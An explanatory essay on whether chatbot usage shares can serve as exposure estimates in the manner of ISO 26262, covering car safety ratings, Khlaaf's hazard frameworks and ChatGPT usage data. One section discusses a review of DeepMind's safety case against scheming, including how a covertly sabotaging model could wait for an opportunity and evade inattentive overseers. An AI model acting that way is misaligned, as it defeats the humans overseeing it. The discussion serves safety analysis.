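# Usage Frequencies as Exposure Estimates in Language Model Risk Assessment

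## How exposure works in automotive and functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2011 and revised in 2018. Carmakers use it early in development to decide how much care a function such as braking or steering assistance needs. They rate how severe a harm would be and how likely the people involved are to avert it. They also rate exposure, which is how often or how long a vehicle is in a situation where a given malfunction could cause harm.

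Companies that provide large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now publish figures on how often people use them for programming, writing or health questions. Some researchers estimate risk by multiplying such figures by failure rates and severities, using them as a measure of exposure like the one in car safety. Whether the figures are suitable for this depends on what exposure means to safety engineers and why they can measure it on the road.

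### From a malfunction to an integrity level

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out the procedure, which is called hazard analysis and risk assessment. It starts from an "item", the function under study, described by what it does for the vehicle. The detailed design need not exist yet, and engineers ignore any safety mechanisms they plan to build into the item. They list the ways the item could malfunction and pair each resulting hazard with operational situations, which are circumstances of vehicle use such as motorway driving on a wet road. Each pairing is a hazardous event, such as loss of braking (the hazard) on a motorway exit ramp (the operational situation).

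The analysis under ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pothole in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. If the specification of an automated driving system does not require it to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, failing to slow down for a pothole is not a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but perform too poorly to be safe.

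Engineers then rate each hazardous event. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). S3 is the highest class, even for a crash that kills several people. Controllability runs from C0 (anyone can cope) through C1 (more than 99% of average drivers or other road users can avoid the harm) and C2 (between 90% and 99% can) to C3 (fewer than 90% can).

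Exposure has five classes. ISO offers two ways to assign them, based on either the share of operating time a vehicle spends in a situation or how often the situation occurs.

| Class | Share of average operating time | Frequency | Example, by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, incredible | – | – | An aeroplane lands on the motorway |
| E1, very low | Not specified | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | Jump-starting the car |
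| E2, low | Under 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | Snow and ice; motorway exit ramp |
| E3, medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver | Wet road |
| E4, high | Over 10% | Almost every drive | Motorway; country road |

The time method suits a fault that may occur at any moment and does harm if it occurs during the situation. The frequency method suits a fault that is already there when the situation begins and leads to the hazardous event shortly afterwards. The two methods can give very different classes. Reversing takes up less than 1% of driving time, which makes it E2, but it happens on almost every drive, which makes it E4. E2 is reasonable for a steering motor that might cut out at a random moment, but not for a dead sensor that should have warned of a child behind the car, because the danger returns each time the driver selects reverse.

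Some faults go unnoticed for years. An airbag that can no longer deploy harms nobody until there is a crash. For such faults, engineers estimate exposure as σ × T, where σ is the rate at which the situation that makes the fault dangerous occurs, and T is how long the fault goes unnoticed, which may be the whole life of the vehicle. If the situation occurs on average once in fifty years and the fault stays hidden for five, the product is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. This approximates the probability that the situation occurs while the fault is hidden, but only when the product is small. If situations occur independently at a constant rate, the exact probability is 1 − e^(−σT), here about 0.095.

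The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). ISO publishes a lookup table, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the rule behind it, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. An event with a sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any rating, gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

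If a car loses its brakes on an exit ramp, a collision can be fatal (S3), and fewer than 90% of drivers could steer clear of everything in their path (C3). Cars spend under 1% of their time on exit ramps (E2). The sum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the event gets ASIL B. With the same severity and controllability, exposure alone can move the rating across the entire scale, from ASIL A in an E1 situation to C in E3 and D on the open motorway, which is E4.

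Adding class numbers works like adding logarithms. ISO notes that neighbouring exposure classes from E1 to E4 differ by a factor of about ten, as do neighbouring controllability classes from C1 to C3, so adding the numbers amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Severity has no such stated factor, but in the table a roughly tenfold drop in exposure offsets a one-class increase in severity. For example, an S2 event in an E4 situation and an S3 event in an E3 situation, both uncontrollable, each get ASIL C.

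Van Eikema Hommes (2016) criticised that trade in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA comparing six standards. One example is another failure on the same exit ramp. A driver leaves the motorway with adaptive cruise control on, the curve is too tight for the front radar, and the car runs into the one ahead. Severity is S3 and exposure is E2. If one accepts the standard's view that drivers easily cope when an assistance system is unavailable, controllability is C0 or C1, and the event gets no ASIL. Van Eikema Hommes doubted the controllability rating because the evidence for it was unclear, and pointed out that exposure and controllability give an analyst two chances to assign a severe hazard a lower ASIL.

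ISO 26262 has a partial safeguard against this. Engineers derive safety goals, such as "avoid loss of braking", from the hazardous events, and when several events lead to the same goal, it takes the highest ASIL among them. Loss of braking is rated D on the motorway and B on the exit ramp, so the goal is rated D. The standard takes the maximum over situations, whereas an estimate that weights failures by frequency of use takes a sum or an average, even when the inputs look alike.

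The three ratings do not include the frequency of the malfunction itself. Instead, the engineer considers how bad and how likely the circumstances are, and derives from that how rarely the item may fail. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives target values of 10 faults per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines severity with the probability of the mishap, so the failure rate is an input. Multiplying a usage frequency by a measured failure rate and a severity is closer to the military approach than to ISO 26262, although the word "exposure" suggests the latter.

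### How finely to divide the situations

An exposure class depends on how narrowly the analyst defines a situation. Suppose a car spends 30% of its time on motorways (E4), 6% on wet motorways (E3) and 0.8% on wet motorways at night (E2). An analyst who lists only narrow combinations could split one ASIL D event into several ASIL B events without making the car any safer. ISO therefore requires that the level of detail not lower the ASIL inappropriately, and suggests grouping similar situations.

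By contrast, Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014) argue in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* that a mishap typically needs several situations to coincide, so the single situations in the standard's tables can overstate or understate exposure, and combinations give a more accurate estimate. The two positions are compatible if situations are combined only when the harm requires all of them. In ISO's example of a failed child lock, harm occurs only if the child is old enough to unfasten the seatbelt and climbs out just as another car approaches. Brakes that fail on a motorway are dangerous in dry weather and daylight too, so specifying rain and darkness only divides one risk into smaller parts.

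### Exposure in two related standards

ISO 26262 adapts an older and more general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. An informative annex to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) offers methods for setting a safety level, including the risk graph. This is a decision tree that branches on the consequence of an accident, exposure, the chance of avoiding the event, and how often the unwanted event would occur without the safety system. Exposure takes one of two values, depending on whether people are in the hazardous zone rarely to fairly often or frequently to permanently. It concerns people near a machine or plant, whereas exposure in ISO 26262 concerns a vehicle on a road.

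The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has a similar graph with clearer thresholds. According to the German institute for occupational safety (IFA, 2017), the designer chooses F2 if someone has to reach into the danger zone more often than once every 15 minutes, or if exposure lasts longer than one twentieth of the machine's operating time. Otherwise F1 applies. A press that a worker loads by hand on every cycle is F2, and a machining centre that someone sets up once a year is F1. The rating is the same whether one person is exposed each time or several people take turns. Going from F1 to F2 raises the required performance level by one step.

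TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), an engineering blog, reports the same thresholds for the 2023 edition and adds that designers count exposure per shift. More than 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift therefore means F2, even if such a shift occurs only once a month. Averaging over the month would hide this exposure. When data are missing, the rule is to assume the worse class, according to the blog.

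### Why exposure can be estimated for cars

People can list the operational situations of a car. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazardous events from industrial projects, all involving one malfunction, an unintended drive force. They needed only a handful of attributes to describe the circumstances, including manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speed and the other road users present. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The figure covers severity, controllability and written descriptions as well as exposure, and people can agree on a wrong number, but it suggests that trained engineers recognise the same situations. Designers can shorten the list by fixing an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work properly.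 For example, BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

The German car industry association VDA also used statistics on how people drive to compile a catalogue of situations with their exposure classes, which *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) cites as a source for the ratings. Production cars can now supply data too, as in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). Exposure estimates are specific to a place and a population. ISO asks for a representative sample of situations in the target markets, and Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of black ice on a bridge, which drivers meet far more often in Manitoba than in Florida.

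When statistics are unavailable, experts estimate the probability, but Van Eikema Hommes cites psychological research showing that people are bad at judging how likely rare events are. An event seems more likely than it is when it is described vividly. Old data can also mislead if the design or operating context has changed. In such cases, Van Eikema Hommes advises setting the unknown probability to 100%, which leaves severity as the only measure of risk. ISO takes a milder approach and instructs analysts to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. Both approaches raise the rating when exposure is uncertain.

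Most car functions also barely affect where and when people drive, so engineers can use exposure figures from last year's cars for next year's. A new airbag controller, for example, does not lead people to drive over more mountain passes. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that an automated vehicle's own behaviour partly determines which situations it encounters. Engineers therefore cannot assume that figures from earlier vehicles still apply.

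Exposure ratings also assume that nobody chooses the situation in order to do damage. Whether a road is icy doesn't depend on whether a car's brakes are weak, so the share of driving time spent on ice is a fair guide to the chance that a brake fault will happen there. A deliberate attacker could choose to cause the fault on an icy road, so automotive cybersecurity instead rates attack feasibility, which is how easy the attack is to carry out.

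### Why the number of vehicles does not count

ISO forbids engineers to consider how many vehicles are equipped with the item when they estimate exposure. They must assume that every vehicle has it. A function fitted to ten million cars therefore does not get a stricter rating than the same function fitted to a thousand, and a manufacturer cannot argue that exposure is low because only a few buyers ordered the option.

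The exposure class leaves out fleet size because an ASIL governs how well each item has to be built, and a person in a car with a rare option faces the same danger as a person in a car with a common one. Suppose a car runs for 300 hours a year and its item just meets the ASIL D hardware target of 10 faults per billion hours. A thousand such cars will produce 0.003 faults a year, and a million will produce three. The total harm differs by a factor of a thousand, but the risk per car is the same. If fleet size entered the exposure class, a small manufacturer could fit worse brakes than a large one, and each of its customers would face more risk.

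This leaves a gap at the level of society, where the three faults may well matter. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to quantify the net risk of a system as a whole. Manufacturers assess hazards one at a time and deem the system safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. For language models, the corresponding quantity is reach, the absolute number of people or organisations that use a system, and an exposure class does not include it.

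### Usage shares

A usage share is the fraction of messages, conversations or users that falls into one category of use. Providers generally estimate it from a sample of conversations. They remove personal details or keep the text away from human readers, and a language model assigns each message or conversation to a category such as programming or health. Some studies use a fixed list of categories, while in others the software first groups similar conversations and then names the groups.

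An exposure estimate needs a stated unit, because the choice of unit changes the result. For example, one of ten users might send 100 messages about programming over two conversations, while the other nine each have one ten-message conversation about something else. Programming would then account for 53% of messages, 18% of conversations and 10% of users.

Classifier errors distort estimates most for rare categories. Suppose 0.1% of messages concern a dangerous subject, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. The measured share would be about 1.1%, more than ten times the true figure, and nearly all the flagged messages would be false alarms. On the automotive scale, this error would raise the exposure rating from E2 to E3.

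A usage share resembles an exposure estimate. Both are fractions of total use, and both measure how common a circumstance is, not how often the system fails in it. Neither measure accounts for the size of the fleet. A share of messages is like a share of operating time, while the proportion of users who raise a subject in a given month is like the frequency method. A category with 5% of messages would therefore seem to fall into class E3.

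Engineers first identify a malfunction, then define the situations in which it would be dangerous, and only then assign those situations exposure classes. A provider that counts messages about health has not identified a malfunction. Its count includes both people asking how much vitamin C is in an orange and people asking whether to stop taking a heart drug, though a wrong answer is much more dangerous to the second group.

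## Two attempts to classify a general-purpose model as engineers classify a vehicle function

Some safety specialists started with a hazard, as carmakers do, and then asked how often it might lead to harm. One is Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on a hazard analysis at OpenAI before writing a more general framework for the security firm Trail of Bits. In 2026, outside reviewers tried something similar with a Google DeepMind model. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

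### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model until someone defines its operational envelope, the conditions under which it should work. Without one, the task is "intractable" because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against its airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

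Khlaaf therefore adapts the operational design domain from automated driving. The version for AI has five categories:

- the application, with 17 entries such as health, law and finance
- the people involved, from end users to the workers who label training data
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
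- the organisation's assets, such as data and computing power

For each intended application, assessors go through the combinations of the other categories and write down the hazards they find. In one example, an image classifier for skin cancer was trained on data that under-represent some groups, so it may miss cancer in patients who are not white. The entry for this hazard lists health as the application, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic.

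Such an entry is closer to a hazardous event in ISO 26262 than a count of health messages is, because it specifies a malfunction and its trigger. However, Khlaaf's domain restricts operation less than the automotive one does. BMW's traffic-jam system does not work at motorway speeds, whereas a chatbot assessed only for education will usually answer legal questions too. Race and computing power are not conditions that a model can enter or leave, so an assessor can use them to identify possible hazards but not to limit where the model operates. None of the categories records how often people use the model in the circumstances described.

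The claim of intractability is most convincing for frequency. An assessor can judge how bad a missed cancer would be without knowing who uses the classifier, but cannot say how often it will happen. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) shows what a defined domain makes possible for cars. It expresses exposure as the expected number of encounters with a type of scenario per hour of driving:

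E[n] = Σ n × P(n)

Here P(n) is the probability of n encounters in an hour. Suppose other vehicles cut in front of a car once in 20% of hours, twice in 10% and never in the rest. Exposure is then 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 encounters per hour. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting scenarios in driving data, if the data come from the conditions the design domain specifies. Motorway recordings would be a poor guide for a system meant for cities, as would logs from a coding assistant for a medical assistant.

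### Where the likelihood "occasional" could come from

To illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk, Khlaaf uses a language model whose output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical because discrimination may physically or mentally injure several people. Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", which the paper defines as between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ (0.1% to 10%) and describes as "will occur several times". Khlaaf does not derive this figure and writes that determining likelihoods is beyond the scope of the paper. The example is informal, but anyone who applied the framework would need a source for such a number.

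The hazard comes from the earlier work at OpenAI. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code. They rated the severity of biased completions as critical and their likelihood as "probable" before safeguards. With measures such as blocking some completions and restricting use, they lowered the likelihood to "occasional" and kept the severity at critical.

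Khlaaf and colleagues based their estimates of probability on tests of what Codex could do. For example, it could reason about two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. Tests like these can justify a low rating when a model cannot do a task, because it then hardly matters how many people ask. They considered it "improbable" that Codex would help malicious groups build weapons systems, because it could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. But Codex could produce biased code. The trigger for that hazard in the OpenAI analysis is a user asking for a program that classifies people by gender or race, and capability tests do not measure how often this happens.

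Khlaaf's risk index follows MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The table pairs its example probability levels with the decisions OpenAI's analysis gives for a critical hazard at each level.

| Level | Probability | For a single item | For a fleet | OpenAI's decision for a critical hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | 10% or more | Often | Continuously | Stop operations |
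| B, probable | 1% to 10% | Several times | Frequently | Stop operations |
| C, occasional | 0.1% to 1% | Sometime | Several times | Senior management accepts or rejects |
| D, remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely but to be expected | Senior management accepts or rejects |
| E, improbable | Under 0.0001% | Presumably never | Unlikely but possible | Acceptable after management review |

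Khlaaf's range for "occasional" covers both levels B and C of the military standard. OpenAI's decision changes at the boundary between them, so a figure within Khlaaf's range could lead to either stopping operations or leaving the matter to senior management. The verbal description "several times" does not settle which level applies, because it means level B for a single item and level C for a fleet. An analyst can easily tell a single aircraft from a fleet, but could treat a hosted model as either because it is one system that serves all its users.

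A frequency also needs a denominator. The Department of Defense defines frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, such as a number of flight hours or the life of one item. Khlaaf does not specify the exposure. If the range is per completion and a service generates ten million completions a day, between 10,000 and one million of them are biased. If the range is for the entire life of the service, the chance that a biased completion ever occurs is at most one in ten, which is hard to reconcile with "several times".

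The military standard also counts mishaps, while Khlaaf's example concerns biased completions, many of which may not injure anyone. Combining the frequency of all these completions with the severity of the worst outcome would overstate the risk.

With data, an assessor could estimate the likelihood step by step. Suppose 2% of completions contain code that classifies people, 5% of those are biased, and 10% of the biased ones harm someone. Biased completions then make up 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the total, which is the bottom of Khlaaf's range. Harmful ones make up 0.01%, which would count as remote under the military standard. Khlaaf's likelihood combines all three percentages, but only the first, the 2%, is a usage share and resembles exposure in a car.

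### Exposure as breadth of deployment

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats frequency quite differently from Khlaaf. It draws on a review of the safety case DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this instance "internal deployment". The reviewers wanted to know how critical the system was, because that determines how rigorous the argument has to be, much as an ASIL does for a car function. The paper reports that DeepMind had described threats in prose, without a structured rating of severity, exposure or controllability, and had not set a target for reducing risk. DeepMind also had not defined the boundary of the deployed system. The reviewers therefore made their own assessment.

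They rated severity at the highest level, since DeepMind's case is about severe harm from a model that sabotages code, research or decisions. They considered controllability uncertain because scheming is covert by definition, and the people overseeing a model may trust its output too readily or stop paying attention to alerts.

Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". If it meant all of Google, the model might interact with products that serve billions of people, such as Search and Android, and with Waymo's self-driving cars. If it meant only Google DeepMind, the model would work inside one laboratory, though that laboratory's AI systems have effects worldwide. The reviewers write in the main text that exposure could be high under the broad reading, and in an appendix they call it "substantial" under both.

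High severity, substantial exposure and doubtful control together pointed to high criticality. The reviewers say that a comparable profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements, including quantitative risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind's safety case did not meet that standard, but the reviewers note that this is true of the whole field.

Their "exposure" is closer to reach. The number of Android users affects how far harm could spread, and the severity rating already includes worldwide disruption of Google's services, so they count Google's size twice. Under ISO 26262, engineers would instead ask what share of the model's work puts it in a position where sabotage could cause severe harm, such as editing a safety monitor's code.

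A wider deployment could lower that share. Suppose DeepMind's staff give the model 10,000 tasks a day, 30% of which involve such code. If the model were deployed across Google, it might receive a million tasks a day, 3% of them sensitive. On the automotive scale, exposure would fall from E4 to E3, while the number of sensitive tasks would rise from 3,000 to 30,000 a day.

Breadth still matters because a scheming model could wait for an opportunity, and it might need only one. If each task independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of providing an opportunity, the probability of at least one is about 10% on a day with 10,000 tasks and almost 100% on a day with a million. The military standard allows for this kind of reasoning because it describes probability levels for fleets as well as single items. Under the standard, analysts should also define the size of the fleet, but DeepMind had not said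 how widely it deployed the model.

Khlaaf uses "frequency" to mean the likelihood of a hazard, while the reviewers use it to mean the breadth of deployment. Neither assessment includes a measured usage share. A usage share could be one factor in Khlaaf's likelihood, but only if its categories identified requests for code that classifies people. For the DeepMind model, a breakdown of internal tasks by the systems they can change would be more useful than a breakdown by topic.

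### Assuming high exposure when the scope is unknown

Even for cars, Czerny and colleagues call accurate prediction of exposure one of the more difficult parts of setting an ASIL. One way to cope is to follow ISO's instruction to choose the higher class in case of reasonable doubt. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* describes this instruction as compensation for the lack of a truly objective rating method, without which classification depends on the judgement of experts. The instruction also works against the industry's bias towards low ratings, which the paper attributes to the greater expense of satisfying a higher ASIL.

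The same argument applies to AI developers that assess their own models. A developer knows where it has deployed a model, but outsiders often do not. If reviewers assumed low exposure whenever the scope of deployment was unclear, developers would benefit from leaving it unclear. Assuming high exposure gives developers a reason to disclose the scope.

However, *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) warns that needlessly high ratings add expense, complexity and development time. It describes hazardous events that received ASIL C mostly because cars spend so much time on motorways and city roads, and objects that a cruise control system will rarely malfunction at high speed in a city, where speed limits and corners slow cars down. The objection partly confuses exposure with the frequency of malfunctions, which ISO 26262 keeps separate. But if the harm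 requires high speed, "city road" is too broad a situation, and engineers should count only the time that cars drive fast there. This would lower the rating without any assumption about how reliable the cruise control is. Similarly, listing the teams that use Gemini and the systems it can change would do more to establish its exposure than debating the word "internal".

If every unknown exposure defaults to E4, the sum that determines the ASIL is always severity plus controllability plus four, and exposure no longer distinguishes one hazard from another. A model that edits safety code once a year gets the same rating as one that does so all day, although E1 and E4 differ by a factor of about a thousand. This may be acceptable for deciding how thoroughly to review a system, but not for deciding which of two hazards to fix first or for estimating expected harm, where the assumed value would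 determine the answer.

A default rating is meaningful only if evidence can change it. In the main text of the DeepMind review, exposure depends on the scope of deployment, so DeepMind could argue for a lower rating by showing that the scope is narrow. In the appendix, however, exposure is "substantial" whether the model serves one laboratory or all of Google, so evidence about scope can't change the rating and DeepMind has no incentive to disclose it.

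High criticality may still be the right conclusion, but exposure cannot support it as it would for a car. A Department of Defense method for software avoids this problem. Engineers decide how much analysis and testing a function needs based on the severity of a possible mishap and the software's degree of control, without considering likelihood. If they later lack evidence that the software is safe, they treat that lack as a risk. The reviewers could have justified strict requirements for Gemini in the same way, based on the severity of the harm and the systems the model can control, without rating its exposure.

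## ChatGPT's usage shares read as exposure classes

Khlaaf and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no data on how often people use a model for a particular purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides such data for ChatGPT and was the largest study of the subject when it was published. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, wanted to understand the chatbot's economic value rather than measure its risk, but readers can compare their percentages with the thresholds in ISO 26262 to find an exposure class.

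### How the study counted

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled more than a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, covering the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) but not business accounts. According to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, they included only logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages.

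A language model assigned each message to exactly one of 24 topics, which the researchers merged into broader groups such as "practical guidance". The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "make it shorter" means little on its own.

The researchers checked the classifier against human judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. The blog Thoughtful Technologist reports that the check used 149 conversations and that the human judges agreed only moderately about topics, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some topics therefore have no sharp boundary even for people.

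OpenAI has since continued the series as Signals, using the same categories. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists further exclusions, including deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions matter little to an economist, but they leave a safety analyst without data on some of the people most likely to have misused the system, whereas ISO asks for a representative sample of situations.

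### The 2025 shares on the automotive scale

The table uses ISO's thresholds for shares of operating time. The last column gives the ASIL of a failure that could kill someone (S3) and that fewer than 90% of people could avert (C3).

| Topic | Share | Exposure class | ASIL at S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | E4 | D |
| Seeking information | 24% | E4 | D |
| Writing | 24% | E4 | D |
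| Computer programming | 4.2% | E3 | C |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | E3 | C |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | E2 | B |

The top three figures are for mid-2025, and the others are averages over the whole sample period. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports whole-period averages of 28.3%, 21.3% and 28.1% for the top three, which would also be E4.

The classes are coarse. Three groups that together account for nearly 80% of use all fall into E4, which runs from 10% to 100%. At the low end, ISO's time method has no threshold below E2, so role play gets the same class as a request that occurs once in ten million messages.

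The result also depends on how the researchers merged their topics. Translation makes up 4.5% of messages, so it is E3 on its own but E4 as part of writing. Tutoring, at 10.2%, is just inside E4, and a slightly different classifier could move it to E3. Carmakers also choose which situations to merge, but they know which malfunction they are analysing and can ask whether two situations are equally dangerous when it occurs. Chatterji and colleagues instead grouped topics by the kind of help people wanted.

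### What the 2026 figures change

Guidance, writing and information were still the most common uses in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than one billion. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, made up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Its exposure class would therefore be E3 worldwide and E4 in those two countries. An analyst could handle this difference by choosing a target market, as with black ice on the road.

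Programming is harder to classify because its share of use differs between chatbots. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has long attracted programmers, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of its use in February 2026. Programming is therefore E3 on ChatGPT but E4 on Claude. Programmers are also moving to tools outside these samples. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from the chatbot to its programming interface, where software can call the model directly. OpenAI leaves its coding agent, Codex, out of the Signals data and says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot.

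A low programming share on ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about how much code OpenAI's models write. That share could even fall while the total amount of code rises. Agents can also change files and run programs, so the coding work that has moved out of the sample may be more dangerous than what remains.

A topic's share can differ between products without changing its exposure class. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbots, applies the same 24-topic scheme to all of them. Seeking information accounts for 34.2% of messages on ChatGPT and 63.3% on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and both shares are E4. The ChatGPT figure is ten percentage points above the one in the table, though *ShareChat* uses a different sample and classifier. The class does change for multimedia, which is E2 on Perplexity (0.7%) and E3 on Grok (4.4%).

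### Why a topic is not a hazardous situation

The main problem with the table is that it assigns exposure classes to topics without first naming a malfunction, and better samples would not fix this. "Practical guidance" ranges from planning a workout to deciding how much medicine to give a small child, and no single malfunction would make all of it dangerous.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found the same difficulty in a study whose main title is also *How People Use ChatGPT*. They collected complete chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. When they sorted the 202,590 conversations into OpenAI's topics, they noticed that the "practical guidance" topic does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. The "seeking information" topic covers both interpreting symptoms and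 celebrity trivia.

They therefore also used software to group similar conversations without a fixed list of categories. This revealed uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden, such as health and wellness in India and Brazil and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Groups like these are a better starting point for a safety analyst, but "health and wellness" is still a topic, which the analyst would have to divide again according to what could go wrong.

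Suppose the malfunction is that the model states a dose ten times too high. The dangerous situation is a request involving the dose of a drug for which such an error could be fatal. These requests fall under at least three topics. Asking how much to give a particular child counts as practical guidance, asking for the maximum dose of paracetamol counts as seeking information, and asking for a translation of a package leaflet counts as writing. An analyst would have to count the relevant requests across all three.

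The result could be far from any figure in the table. If 5% of messages concern healthcare, 2% of those ask about a dose, and 10% of the dose questions involve a sufficiently dangerous drug, the share is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.01%, which is E2. With the highest severity and controllability ratings, the hazardous event gets ASIL B, whereas it would get ASIL D with the class for practical guidance. Combining the conditions is legitimate here because the harm requires all of them. The analyst should not add a fourth condition, that the user fails to check the packet, because controllability already accounts for it.

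A narrowly defined situation can still get a high rating. On a service for hospital pharmacists, questions about dangerous doses might make up 15% of messages, which would be E4. OpenAI has separately estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, a category much closer to a hazardous situation than any of the 24 topics.

### Messages, conversations, users and time

Once the situation is clear, the analyst still has to decide what to count. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives several figures for the same use:

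| What OpenAI counts | Share concerning healthcare | Class if read as a share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | more than 5% | E3 |
| Regular users, on a given day | about 5% (40 million of 800 million) | E3 |
| Regular users, in a given week | 25% | E4 |

The share of users who raise a subject grows with the length of the period, because more people have had time to raise it. It also grows as people get used to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, users send 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

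ISO's frequency method avoids part of this problem by using how often an average driver meets a situation. The weekly healthcare figure can't be used the same way because it doesn't show whether the same users ask each week. If a different quarter of users asks each week, an average user asks about once a month, which is E3. But if the same quarter asks every week, the other three quarters never ask, and a single class for "the user" fits neither group well.

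The shares also depend on whether conversations or messages are sampled. Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they sampled conversations and then picked one message from each, so a chat with two messages counted as much as one with two hundred. The Signals series samples messages directly, and OpenAI acknowledges that this changes some of the shares. If programming chats have three times as many messages as others, a 4.2% share of conversations becomes 12.6 / (12.6 + 95.8), or about 12%, of messages, and programming moves from E3 to E4.

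Both methods give heavy users more weight than light ones. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, a quarter of participants had 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more. A topic that the second group raises often can look common even if most people never raise it.

None of these units measures time, which the thresholds are based on. A user can spend two minutes on twenty short messages about a film, or send one instruction that keeps a coding agent running for hours. For agents, hours of operation or the number of actions would be closer to a car's operating time than the number of messages is.

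The distinction ISO makes between its two methods can help with the choice. If a model might occasionally garble a number in any message, the share of messages is suitable, just as the share of driving time is for a steering motor that might cut out at any moment. But a model may also have learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, so that it tends to give the same wrong answer whenever somebody asks. That fault is already there when the question arrives, like the dead sensor on the back of a reversing car. An analyst would then want to know how many such questions each user asks per month, even if they make up a tiny part of use, and a list of topic shares does not provide that number.

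### The denominator and the question

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) examines the same problem in data on automated driving. Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving, and NHTSA, the US regulator, collects crash reports. Both are useful for spotting problems, but people also use them to rank companies, which Lin and colleagues consider a mistake.

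They argue that every recorded event depends on both the system's behaviour and the number of opportunities it had. A company whose cars drive ten times as far will have more crashes even if the cars are equally safe, and a model with more users will produce more failures even if it is equally reliable. A count alone cannot separate behaviour from opportunity, so an evaluator has to divide it by some measure of exposure, and the choice of measure determines which population the rate describes. They call exposure "part of the evaluation target" and say analysts should not treat it as a later correction.

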